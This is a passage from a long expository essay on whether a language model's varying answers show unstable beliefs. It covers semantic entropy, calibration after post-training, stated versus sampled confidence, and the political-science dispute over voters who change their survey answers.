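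The simplest version of semantic entropy only counts answers. If N answers fall into groups of size c₁, c₂ and so on, the entropy is −Σⱼ (cⱼ/N) ln(cⱼ/N). A fuller version weights each answer by the probability the model gave to its tokens. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well, which is useful because many companies do not reveal token probabilities.

### Three samples of ten answers

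Suppose that three questions each get ten answers.

| Question | Answers | Entropy of the exact wordings | Semantic entropy | Can all ten be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | "Paris" (4), "It's Paris" (3), "France's capital is Paris" (3) | 1.09 | 0 | Yes |
| When did the bridge open? | "1931" (5), "1932" (5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | No |
| Name a prime number below 12. | "2", "3", "5", "7", "11" (2 each) | 1.61 | 1.61 | Yes |

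For the capital of France, the shares of the three wordings are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. They contribute 0.367, 0.361 and 0.361 to the entropy, for a total of 1.09. But all three wordings entail one another, so they form a single group with a share of 1. Since ln 1 is 0, the semantic entropy is 0.

The two years for the bridge do not entail each other, so grouping changes nothing and both measures equal ln 2, or 0.69. The 40–35–25 split between Fincher, Coppola and Tarantino has a semantic entropy of 1.08, almost the same as the entropy of the three wordings of "Paris", although those wordings all make the same claim.

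The primes form five groups of equal size, so both measures equal ln 5, or 1.61. Semantic entropy is therefore more than twice as high for this sample as for the one about the bridge, even though every answer is right. A mathematician asked ten times to name a prime below 12 might produce the same list. Her answers would differ in meaning, but she would believe throughout that all five numbers are prime.

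Semantic entropy cannot detect this because it depends only on whether two answers mean the same thing, not whether both could be right. The entailment test could supply some of the missing information. Farquhar and colleagues had the judging model choose between entailment, contradiction and neutral, but their method puts answers in separate groups whether the model chooses "neutral" or "contradiction". Counting only contradictions would come closer to what the second premise requires.

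### Asking whether the model accepts each answer

A more direct check is to ask the model about each answer separately. Someone who has collected the five primes can ask "Is 7 a prime number below 12?" in a new conversation, then do the same for the other four. The conversations should be new because a model that has just written "7" may say yes only because of that earlier answer. Each question needs several repetitions, since sampling affects "yes" and "no" answers too. The list should also include wrong answers such as 9, to detect a model that says yes to everything.

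If the model accepts all five primes and rejects 9, its varying answers did not conflict. In the bridge example, a model that nearly always accepts 1931 and rejects 1932 has a consistent position that the original sample did not show. If it accepts each year about half the time, it seems as undecided as its first answers suggested. If it nearly always accepts both, its answers are stable but contradict each other.

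Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, explain why a model's answers and its yes-or-no judgements should differ. Their example is the question "What's an example of a noble gas?", which has seven correct answers. A model will name helium far more often than oganesson, a rare artificial element, but a good judge should accept either answer with probability near 1.

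They describe an ideal agent that never gives an answer it believes to be wrong. For this agent, the probability of naming an answer equals the probability that it accepts the answer, multiplied by the probability that it picks that answer from those it accepts. Suppose it accepts helium and oganesson with a probability of 0.99 each. If it picks helium half the time and oganesson once in 1,000 times, it will name helium in 49.5% of conversations and oganesson in about 0.1%, even though it is equally sure of both.

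Real models fall short of this ideal. Rodriguez and colleagues note that even leading models sometimes give a high probability to an answer and then judge it to be wrong. In one task, a model had to turn a sentence about a pair of boots into an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. It gave a high probability to a short email with only a few, but rejected the same email when asked to check it. In this case, the judgement seems the better guide to what the model represents as correct, since the short email was probable partly because it was generic and close to the task's wording. But the yes-or-no judgement is also just behaviour, and it can be wrong too.

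### Errors in the grouping

Semantic entropy also depends on grouping the answers correctly. Farquhar and colleagues report a case in which Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model from Meta, sometimes dated the launch of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service to 1 October 1998 and sometimes only to 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the program put the answers in two groups and flagged the answer as unreliable, although the answers agreed. The same rule would separate "Queens, New York" from "New York City" as Feynman's birthplace.

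For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which groups two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This rule groups "1998" with "1 October 1998", but it would also group "1998" with "5 March 1998", even though the two full dates conflict. The program compares a new answer with only one member of each group, so the result can depend on the order of the answers. If "1998" comes first, both full dates can join its group, and the grouping no longer shows the conflict.

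Long answers are also harder to assess because they contain many claims. When Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people, they found that resampling a sentence often changed its topic, for example from the person's family to their profession. Such a change does not show whether the model knows either fact. So they used a language model to split each biography into single claims and to write questions that each claim would answer. They then put those questions to GPT-4 and measured the semantic entropy of its replies. Of the 150 claims, 45 were false, and this method predicted which ones better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Its main weakness was that some questions did not address the main point of the claim.

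Even when answers are grouped perfectly, a small sample can give the wrong entropy. A model that gives one answer with a probability of 0.95 will give it ten times in a row about 60% of the time, and the measured entropy will then be 0 although the true value is about 0.2 or more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) reduces this error by estimating a range of plausible answer distributions instead of treating the sample frequencies as the true probabilities. Its method detected wrong answers as well as the original method did, with 59% of the samples.

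### Spread as a sign of error

Researchers used semantic entropy to catch mistakes before anyone used it to argue about belief. Farquhar and colleagues used it to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed could have produced a different answer. In their example, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

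They tested six models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions from each of five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real search queries and school mathematics. For each question, a model gave ten answers for measuring entropy and one more at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-4 judged whether that extra answer matched the reference. The researchers then checked whether answers were wrong more often when semantic entropy was high.

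They scored the result by AUC, short for "area under the curve". If you pick at random one question the model got wrong and one it got right, the AUC is the probability that the wrong answer has the higher semantic entropy, with a tie counting as half. A perfect detector gets 1, and one whose scores are unrelated to correctness gets 0.5. Semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790 over the 30 combinations of model and question set, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

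These models are old, but the result still matters. Most of the questions had one right answer, so two answers with different meanings usually could not both be right, and how much the answers varied in meaning was related to which questions the models got wrong. Sampling noise unrelated to the model's knowledge could not have produced an AUC of 0.790. However, the experiment does not show that a model whose answers vary widely lacks the relevant knowledge altogether.

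In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took factual questions that two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, had answered wrongly and asked them again with different wordings, instructions and sampling settings that added no information. At least one version got the right answer for 62% of these questions. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but applied it inconsistently. This may overstate what the models knew, because the right answer typically appeared in only 13% to 17% of the rewordings, and some of those answers could have been lucky guesses.

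For another 36% of the missed questions, the models were wrong every time and never expressed doubt. When the researchers added an instruction that allowed "I don't know", this share fell to 4%. For 32% of the missed questions, the models now gave no right answer but admitted uncertainty at least once. Many of the confident wrong answers were apparently guesses that the original instructions had encouraged.

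### Several right answers or missing knowledge

A model's answers can vary because the question allows several or because the model does not know which one is right. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, illustrate the difference with diabetes. People with type 1 diabetes lack one particular hormone, insulin, but someone with type 2 diabetes who asks which medication to take could reasonably get any of several answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas.

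Tomov and colleagues compare the model's answer distribution, p, with an ideal distribution over the right answers, p*. They split the total uncertainty into two parts:

CE(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the entropy of the ideal distribution and represents the variety the question itself allows. The last term, KL(p*‖p), is the sum of p* ln(p*/p) over all the answers. It measures how far the model's distribution is from the ideal one and represents missing knowledge.

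Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If both are right and equally common, p* is also half and half, so all 0.69 nats of uncertainty come from the question and none from missing knowledge. If only one is right, p* assigns that answer a probability of 1, so all 0.69 nats come from missing knowledge. The model's answer distribution is the same in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation using only this distribution can separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Determining whether varying answers conflict therefore requires evidence from outside the sample, such as facts about the question or the model's replies to other questions.

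In 2024, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues proposed one source of such evidence, a method called iterative prompting. A researcher asks the model a question, inserts the model's answer into the prompt as a possible answer, and asks again. The inserted answer should have little effect on a model with knowledge of the subject, whereas a model without that knowledge tends to copy it. The more the later answers depend on the earlier ones, the more knowledge the model presumably lacks.

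Tomov and colleagues tested iterative prompting and semantic entropy on six models. They used a concordance score, which works like AUC. It is the probability that, of two questions, the one the model knows less about gets the higher uncertainty score, and chance would give 0.5. On trivia questions with a single answer, semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 and iterative prompting 0.69 to 0.90. On 468 questions with several right answers, from the MAQA collection, the ranges fell close to chance, at 0.52 to 0.59 and 0.53 to 0.60. For the questions with the most varied right answers, many of the scores were reversed, so that a wider spread went with better knowledge. Tomov and colleagues suggest that iterative prompting fails because it assumes models resist misleading text more than they do.

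Their definition of missing knowledge is open to question. They estimated the ideal distribution of answers by counting how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact. When the question asks for one essential component of the fire triangle, this gives heat a share of 0.35, fuel 0.36 and oxygen 0.29. A model that always answered "oxygen" would count as lacking much of the knowledge, even though every answer was correct. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that researchers do not agree on how a perfect model should divide its answers among several correct ones.

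The main finding does not depend on this definition, because an experiment that marked answers right or wrong had a similar result. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, wrote 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question had a single right answer, one had several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one was too vague to answer without more information. They measured how well uncertainty scores identified the wrong answers of five models, on a scale where 0 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one right answer and 0.429 on those with several. All 16 methods they tested did worse when several answers were right. A method that asks the model to state its confidence dropped the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

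A model that knows more can even give more varied answers. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) covers 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six right answers. As the number of right answers rose, models were right more often, but their repeated answers agreed less, so confidence estimates based on that agreement fell too. The effect was stronger in larger models, because they alternated among a wider set of correct answers. In these cases, it would be wrong to treat variation as a sign of unstable belief.

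Different answers to a vague question may not conflict. "Who won the championship in 2024?" does not specify the sport, so a model that names a football team in one conversation and a basketball team in another has answered two different questions. But Goloburda and colleagues found that models usually settled on one interpretation and answered it confidently, and almost never asked what the user meant. The models' answers could therefore be very consistent even though the question had no definite answer. On a mix of vague and clear questions, semantic entropy scored 0.444.

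One remedy is to measure ambiguity separately. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes examining a question's possible interpretations before looking at any answers, because the answers also reflect what the model does not know. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adjusts the uncertainty score using an estimate of the question's ambiguity. These methods suit vague questions better than clear questions with several right answers, where there is nothing to clarify.

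For clear questions, asking for all the right answers at once may be enough. *MAQA* (2024) introduced the collection of questions that Tomov and colleagues later used. It found that entropy and agreement between answers still tracked models' knowledge when questions had several right answers. Tomov and colleagues explain that the models in that experiment had to give every answer together. A model that knows the five primes below 12 can give the same complete list each time, so variation in the list is more likely to come from missing knowledge.

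### Mistakes that a model repeats

Semantic entropy cannot reveal an error that a model makes every time. If a model says in all ten conversations that the capital of Australia is Sydney, its semantic entropy is 0, the same as if it always gave the right answer, Canberra. Farquhar and colleagues did not intend their method to detect such errors.

These errors are common on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers on it with an AUC of only 0.58 for Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across the four models they compared. Asking the models whether an answer was true did little better, with scores between 0.44 and 0.64. On three ordinary sets of questions, the same method reached 0.93 to 0.95 for Qwen2-7B. Cho and colleagues argue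 that the models confidently assert the misconceptions, so measures based on the models' output reflect what the models believe and not whether it is correct.

If that is right, the low AUC is a problem for detecting errors but not for measuring how settled a model is, since someone with a stable false belief would also repeat it every time. But a model might instead repeat a misconception because people usually write it after such a question, without representing it as true.

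Cho and colleagues found some evidence of a gap between what models output and what they represent internally. Probes of the models' internal vectors distinguished right from wrong answers on TruthfulQA with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.94. Pushing the vectors of a version of Qwen2-7B in the direction that the probe associated with correctness lowered the model's error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. This information therefore seems to affect the model's answers somewhat.

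This is still weak evidence that the model knows Sydney is the wrong answer. The researchers trained the probes on answers already marked right or wrong, and the models read finished answers instead of writing their own. Probes trained only on TruthfulQA did poorly on three other sets of questions, with average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 across eight models, so they fall short of Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of uniformity. Training on several sets together raised the average to between 0.73 and 0.91 for the five larger models, so part of the signal may be more general.

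## Whether the frequency of an answer measures confidence

Premise 3 of the argument is that the answer distribution reflects what the model believes. In the simplest version, the model's credence in an answer equals how often it gives that answer. If a model names Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 conversations, its credence that he directed the film would be 0.95. If it names him in 40, its credence would be 0.40.

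Keeling and Street doubt that anyone is yet justified in inferring a language model's credence in an answer from how often it gives that answer. They use "credence" to mean a real mental state that combines with desires to cause behaviour, as a person's degree of confidence does. They think language models plausibly have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. Even if models do have them, the usual methods may fail to measure them.

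### Three ways to measure a credence

Researchers can ask a model how confident it is, count how often it gives each answer over many conversations, or look up the probabilities it gives to particular tokens.

A model's stated confidence is sampled like any other answer, so a single report could be wrong by chance even if the model has a credence. Someone could ask 100 times and infer a credence of about 0.95 if most replies fell between 93% and 97%. But this method also relies on counting answers, so it has the same problems as other counting methods. Keeling and Street also point out that models are trained to mimic human language, including the way people talk about their confidence. A model's report may therefore be weaker evidence of its confidence than a person's report would be.

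Token probabilities are also hard to convert into credences, which attach to propositions rather than tokens. Suppose someone asks "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60, "Sure" 0.10, "No" 0.15, "Probably" 0.12 and irrelevant tokens 0.03. Taking the probability of "Yes" as the credence gives 0.60, but "Sure" means the same thing, and adding it gives 0.70. Dividing by the total for clear affirmations and denials, to remove the irrelevant tokens, gives 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. But this also excludes "Probably", which does express an attitude to the question, and it is not obvious how to combine a 12% chance of saying "Probably" with a 70% chance of saying yes. The probabilities may also change if the question is reworded as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?"

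Frequencies avoid some of these difficulties, since anyone can group answers by meaning before counting them. Their main weakness is that they depend on temperature and top-p, but Keeling and Street suggest that setting both to 1 is not arbitrary, because sampling then uses exactly the probabilities that the model learned in training.

This answers the objection about settings, but they still see no positive reason to treat the frequencies as credences. Nobody has described a mechanism that would make a model with a credence of 0.95 in Fincher name him 95% of the time, and a person who is 95% sure of an answer doesn't give a different one 5% of the time.

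### What different kinds of training favour

The search for such a mechanism has to start with training, because training sets the probabilities. Suppose there are many questions, each about whether a different bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. 1931 is right for 70% of them, and nothing a network has learned helps it tell one bridge from another. The reasonable credence in 1931 is then 0.7 for every bridge.

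A network that learns by predicting text incurs a loss equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct continuation. If it gives 1931 a probability of q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The slope of this curve is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7, so the network does best if it gives 1931 a probability of 0.7. Sampling at a temperature of 1 will then produce that answer 70% of the time.

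In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer and receives a reward, in this example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose one answer has a 0.7 chance of being correct and the other has a 0.3 chance, and the model gives the first with probability q. Its average reward is 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q, which is highest when q is 1 and the model always gives the first answer.

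| How often the model answers 1931 | Average prediction loss (lower is better) | Average reward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.765 | 0.66 |
| 99% | 1.389 | 0.696 |
| 100% | infinite | 0.70 |

The evidence about the bridges is the same in both cases, so a model could give an answer 100% of the time while having a credence of 0.7 in it. A person who was 70% sure of 1931 and won a prize for each correct answer would also say 1931 every time.

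### Why frequencies match accuracy in base models

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer the best available reply to the worry about a missing mechanism. Their reply applies to base models, which have only learned to predict text. They group a model's answers by meaning and treat the share of the largest group as its confidence. A model is calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy. For example, among questions where the largest group makes up 70% of the sample, the answer it represents should be right 70% of the time.

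Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a badly calibrated model could easily be improved. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model's more frequent answer makes up 70% of its samples but is right only 60% of the time. Moving 10 percentage points of probability to the other answer each time would cut the model's average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They then assume, without a full proof, that training finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

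The adjustment has to start with the first token, so the model needs information about its likely answers before it writes one. The theory therefore predicts that a model will be well calibrated on questions where it can easily predict the distribution of its own answers.

To test this, the researchers sampled 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1, using two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's answer distribution from the question alone. Models tended to be better calibrated when this distribution was easy to learn.

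Base models were no longer well calibrated when they reasoned at length about mathematics, since a model usually cannot predict its answer before working through the problem. Frequency understated the models' reliability. On school mathematics problems, the most common answer was almost always right, even though it often made up only a modest share of the sampled answers.

So when a base model answers directly, there is a reason for the frequencies of its answers to carry information about its accuracy. This does not yet show that the frequencies measure credences. The theory requires the network to represent which answer it is likely to give, but Nakkiran and colleagues stress that it need not represent which answer is correct. Keeling and Street cite a warning that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person.

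An internal state that tracks reliability and shapes what the model says arguably does much of what a credence does. But a credence should also guide other choices, such as which bets to accept or when to look something up, and counting answers to one question doesn't test whether the state does this.

### How rewards change the frequencies

The models most people use have had further training, called post-training. It often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example answers written by people or by other models. Developers then usually train the model on human preferences between answers, or on rewards for answers that a program can check.

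Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, prove that a model can maximise a pure reward for correctness by giving a single correct output with a probability of 1. Their claim that every optimum has this form is too strong, because a model that alternates between two correct outputs gets the same reward. But Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a model is unlikely to keep the two in balance. In their simplified account of training, the push towards an answer equals its current probability multiplied by the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.2, the average reward is 0.8, and each correct answer's reward of 1 exceeds it by 0.2. The push is then 0.10 for the more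 common answer and 0.06 for the other, so the gap between their probabilities widens although they are equally good. This drift slows as the wrong answers disappear and the average reward approaches 1.

Developers often restrain this process with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. *On-Policy Self-Distillation* gives the solution, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

 

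*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the full derivation and describes the result as the starting model tilted by the reward. In the bridge example, the average rewards are 0.7 for 1931 and 0.3 for 1932. If the starting probabilities are also 0.7 and 0.3, a β of 0.4 raises the probability of 1931 to 0.86, and a β of 0.1 raises it to 0.99.

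The developers choose β, and their choice distorts frequencies much as temperature does. Sampling at a temperature of 1 cannot undo this distortion, because it is now part of the model's parameters. Keeling and Street favoured that temperature because it preserves the estimates that the model learned from predicting text. Reward training changes those estimates before any sampling takes place, which weakens the case for treating a temperature of 1 as special.

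### What post-training does in practice

Recent work generally finds that post-training worsens calibration. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later training makes them less so even when it improves their accuracy. One cause is that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing earns a better score on average. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes another cause. Developers often train a second model to score answers, and these scoring models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct.

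Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained further only by supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version also trained on preferences was much worse. This fits the theory, since the first two learned only from prediction loss. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for correct answers, and its average confidence on competition mathematics rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. A measure that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so the model was already badly overconfident and the rewards made it somewhat worse.

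Post-training also makes answers less varied. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, through each stage of its training. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The final reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's variety, and the final version that answers directly kept 34%.

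Rewards alone cannot explain this loss, because versions that went straight from the base model to reward training kept 93% of the variety. The reasoning version lost 62% during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned to predict text from just two other models, and regained a little during reward training. Prediction training matches the frequencies in the training text, which may explain the loss during fine-tuning. In the bridge example, if the text comes from two models that nearly always answer 1931, the network will learn to do the same, and its frequencies will reflect how often those models give each answer.

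Variety fell partly because the reasoning version made fewer errors. On school mathematics problems, it got 93% of single attempts right, against 56% for the base model. But on a test of following instructions, 83% of the loss in variety remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers. They sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so the percentages might differ at a temperature of 1.

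A model can also give much the same answer each time without knowing the correct one. Li, Dai and Li (2026) found in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* that about 12% of one tuned model's errors were identical in all ten runs.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), Jang, Kim and Lee give the clearest sign that tuned models do not turn probabilities into frequencies. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to choose between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. At a temperature of 1, it chose the first option in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to the other option, so it was responding to the instruction. It could also describe the 70–30 split accurately in a single reply. On some of these tasks, the leading token scored so far above the others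 that the right split would have required a temperature of about 17, but the highest setting available was 2.

Tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all did worse at such tasks than their base versions, although the base versions were also unreliable. In OLMo-2, another open model, the error grew at every stage of post-training. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar gap between understanding a distribution and sampling from it. It also reports that reordering the options changed which ones a model preferred.

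These experiments gave the models a distribution to follow and did not test the models' own uncertainty. Still, they show that a tuned model can represent an option's probability as 0.7 and choose that option every time. Developers could train models to make the frequency of an answer more informative. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes rewarding correct answers for agreeing with the other samples and wrong answers for disagreeing with them. After such training, a low frequency may be a useful sign of error, but this would not show that frequency measures a credence.

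### Random draws or best guesses

Even at a temperature of 1, a model may compute a single best estimate and give it every time. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how this can mislead researchers who try to infer a model's priors (its expectations before it sees any particular evidence).

The main experiment adapts a method that psychologists use with people. The researchers tell a model how many of 10 coin flips came up heads and ask it to predict the number of heads in 100 flips. They treat the prediction as the bias of a simulated coin, flip that coin 10 times, put the new result into a fresh prompt, and repeat the process. If the model draws each estimate at random from its credences given the flips, the estimates will eventually follow its prior. An earlier study using this procedure found that the estimates clustered at 0% and 100% heads, as if the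 model's prior were that every coin is completely biased.

Cui and Yu point out that a model with no such expectation could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model always multiplies the number of heads by ten. After 7 heads it predicts 70, and the simulated coin might then give 8 heads, so it next predicts 80. The predictions can keep changing until the coin gives 10 heads or none. After 10 heads the model predicts 100, and the simulated coin lands heads every time from then on. A series that starts at 7 heads ends at all heads with a probability of 0.7 and at all tails with a probability of 0.3. The researchers would then mistake an effect of their own procedure for the model's prior.

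Starting the series at different numbers of heads can reveal this, because random draws from the model's credences should lead to the same final distribution from any reasonable start, whereas the multiplying rule gives results that depend on the start. Cui and Yu tried six models from 2024 at a temperature of 1. GPT-4o mini's results depended on the start almost exactly as the multiplying rule predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached its own distribution regardless of the start, and the distributions for the two Claude models centred on a fair coin. GPT-4o always ended at all heads, apparently because it followed a nearly fixed rule but avoided predicting zero heads.

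In a second task, the models estimated how long a man of a given age would live, and the researchers drew a new age at random between 1 and that estimate. Every model reached a similar distribution from different starting points. So a model such as GPT-4o mini can seem to follow a fixed rule on one question and draw its answers at random on another.

The test is better at ruling out random draws than at confirming them. Suppose a model adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the 10 flips it sees and always reports the resulting proportion. After seeing 7 heads, it would predict about 67 in the next 100 flips. This rule involves no randomness, but it never gets stuck at all heads or all tails, so it leads to the same final distribution from any start. That distribution is narrower than the prior behind the rule, which treats every possible bias as equally likely. A researcher who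 mistook the final distribution for the model's prior would conclude that the model was more confident that coins are fair than it was.

The same uncertainty applies when a model answers "Fincher" 95 times in 100. That frequency can match the model's credence in Fincher only if the model draws its answers in proportion to its credences. If the model usually gives its best guess, the frequency mostly shows which answer it ranks as most likely.

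### When stated probabilities agree with frequencies

A model that always gives its best guess could still express its uncertainty by stating a probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, designed a reward that encourages this. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and it receives 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that score. They prove that a model maximizes its expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right.

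In the bridge example, the ideal model answers 1931 every time and reports a confidence of 0.7, for an average reward of 0.49. Claiming certainty would lower the average to 0.40. The difference between the answer's 100% frequency and its stated probability of 70% is therefore not an error.

Damani and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, with some of those paragraphs removed. With ordinary correctness rewards, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 0.37. With the new reward, the gap fell to 0.03 and accuracy stayed almost the same, at 62.1% compared with 63.0% under the ordinary reward. On six other sets of questions, the gap shrank less, from 0.46 to 0.21.

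*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with agreement across repeated answers in models without this training. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash answered 99 trivia questions and stated their confidence, then answered each question three more times. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.937 for Claude and 0.956 for DeepSeek. Agreement with the three extra answers had an AUC of 0.790 for Claude and 0.765 for DeepSeek. Claude repeated two of its eight errors in all three extra answers, and DeepSeek repeated four of its nine.

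This comparison puts frequencies at a disadvantage, because three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement and each model made fewer than ten errors. Stated confidence was also imperfect, since it shifted by 0.04 to 0.08 on average when Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the question about confidence.

Smaller models do much worse at stating their confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that tuned models with three to nine billion parameters state nearly maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the confidence implied by token probabilities on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy.

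Models also have difficulty describing their own answer distributions. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that might answer "Paris", "Toulouse" or "Marseille" could mention all three and say how likely each was. Even reasoning models struggled to do this from the question alone, but models could summarize the distribution faithfully after seeing a sample of their own answers. A model's stated probability therefore doesn't simply report how often it gives an answer, though it may be a noisy sign of the belief underlying those frequencies.

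An answer's frequency and the model's stated confidence in it agree most reliably on easy questions, where both are close to 100% for the correct answer. On harder questions, they agree on average if both are calibrated for the same answers, because both averages then equal the model's accuracy. They can still differ on a particular question, and reward training tends to widen the difference by making the most common answer more frequent without making it more likely to be true.

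## How one steady belief can produce varying answers

Premise 4 of the argument is that a system with a stable belief would assert it nearly every time someone asked. Most people would probably say the same of humans. Political scientists have re-interviewed voters since the 1940s, and many voters change their answers. The long dispute over whether such voters have any opinions at all is the closest precedent for the dispute about language models.

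### Voters who change their answers

In January 1980, interviewers asked a sample of Americans whether it was important to try hard to get along with Russia or a mistake to try too hard. In June they asked the same people again. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only about half gave the same answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. A question about government services had a similar result.

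Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many people who change their answers have no opinion and choose more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. His best evidence came from voters who answered the same questions three times over four years. Their first answers predicted their third answers just as well as their second answers did. If their opinions had gradually shifted, the second answers should have been better predictors because they were more recent. Converse concluded that some voters had fixed opinions and the rest answered at random.

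Achen (1975) replied that voters have steady attitudes, but that survey questions and their answer options are too vague to measure them accurately. He estimated that this vagueness accounted for nearly all the inconsistency in voters' answers.

His reply resembles the basic equation of classical test theory, which *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) gives as X = T + E, where X is the observed answer, T is the true score and E is the measurement error. If T never changes and each interview adds a new, independent error, the correlation between answers in any two interviews is Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E)), however much time separates them. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is 0.5 after both two years and four. Steady attitudes measured with error therefore produce the same pattern that Converse took as a sign of random answers.

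Zaller and Feldman were dissatisfied with both sides. "Measurement error" made up half or more of the variation in typical answers, but nobody had explained what it consisted of. Their earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (1987), described the dispute as one between "vague minds" and "vague questions" and suggested that people are often ambivalent. Interviewers invited people to talk about three political issues in May and again in June 1987, and about two-thirds gave at least one reason on each side of an issue.

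They call these conflicting reasons considerations. In their theory, a person who hears a question thinks of a few considerations, partly by chance, though recent thoughts are more likely to come up. The person then bases the answer on the average of those considerations. One teacher in the survey strongly favoured more government spending in May, because schools needed the money. In June the same teacher wanted spending cut because government was too big, and did not mention schools.

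Suppose the teacher has ten considerations, six for more spending and four against. If one comes to mind at random, the teacher will favour more spending 60% of the time. If three come to mind at random and the majority decides, the figure is 67%. The set of ten considerations stays the same throughout, although Zaller and Feldman would not call it a true attitude to spending.

Recent experiments suggest that none of these accounts explains most of the variation. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice within one survey, separated by a few similar questions, so that nothing relevant could change in between. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents switched answers, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. Better-worded questions made no significant difference. Placing an identical question just before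 both copies also made no significant difference, although it should have steadied the answers if passing considerations were the main cause.

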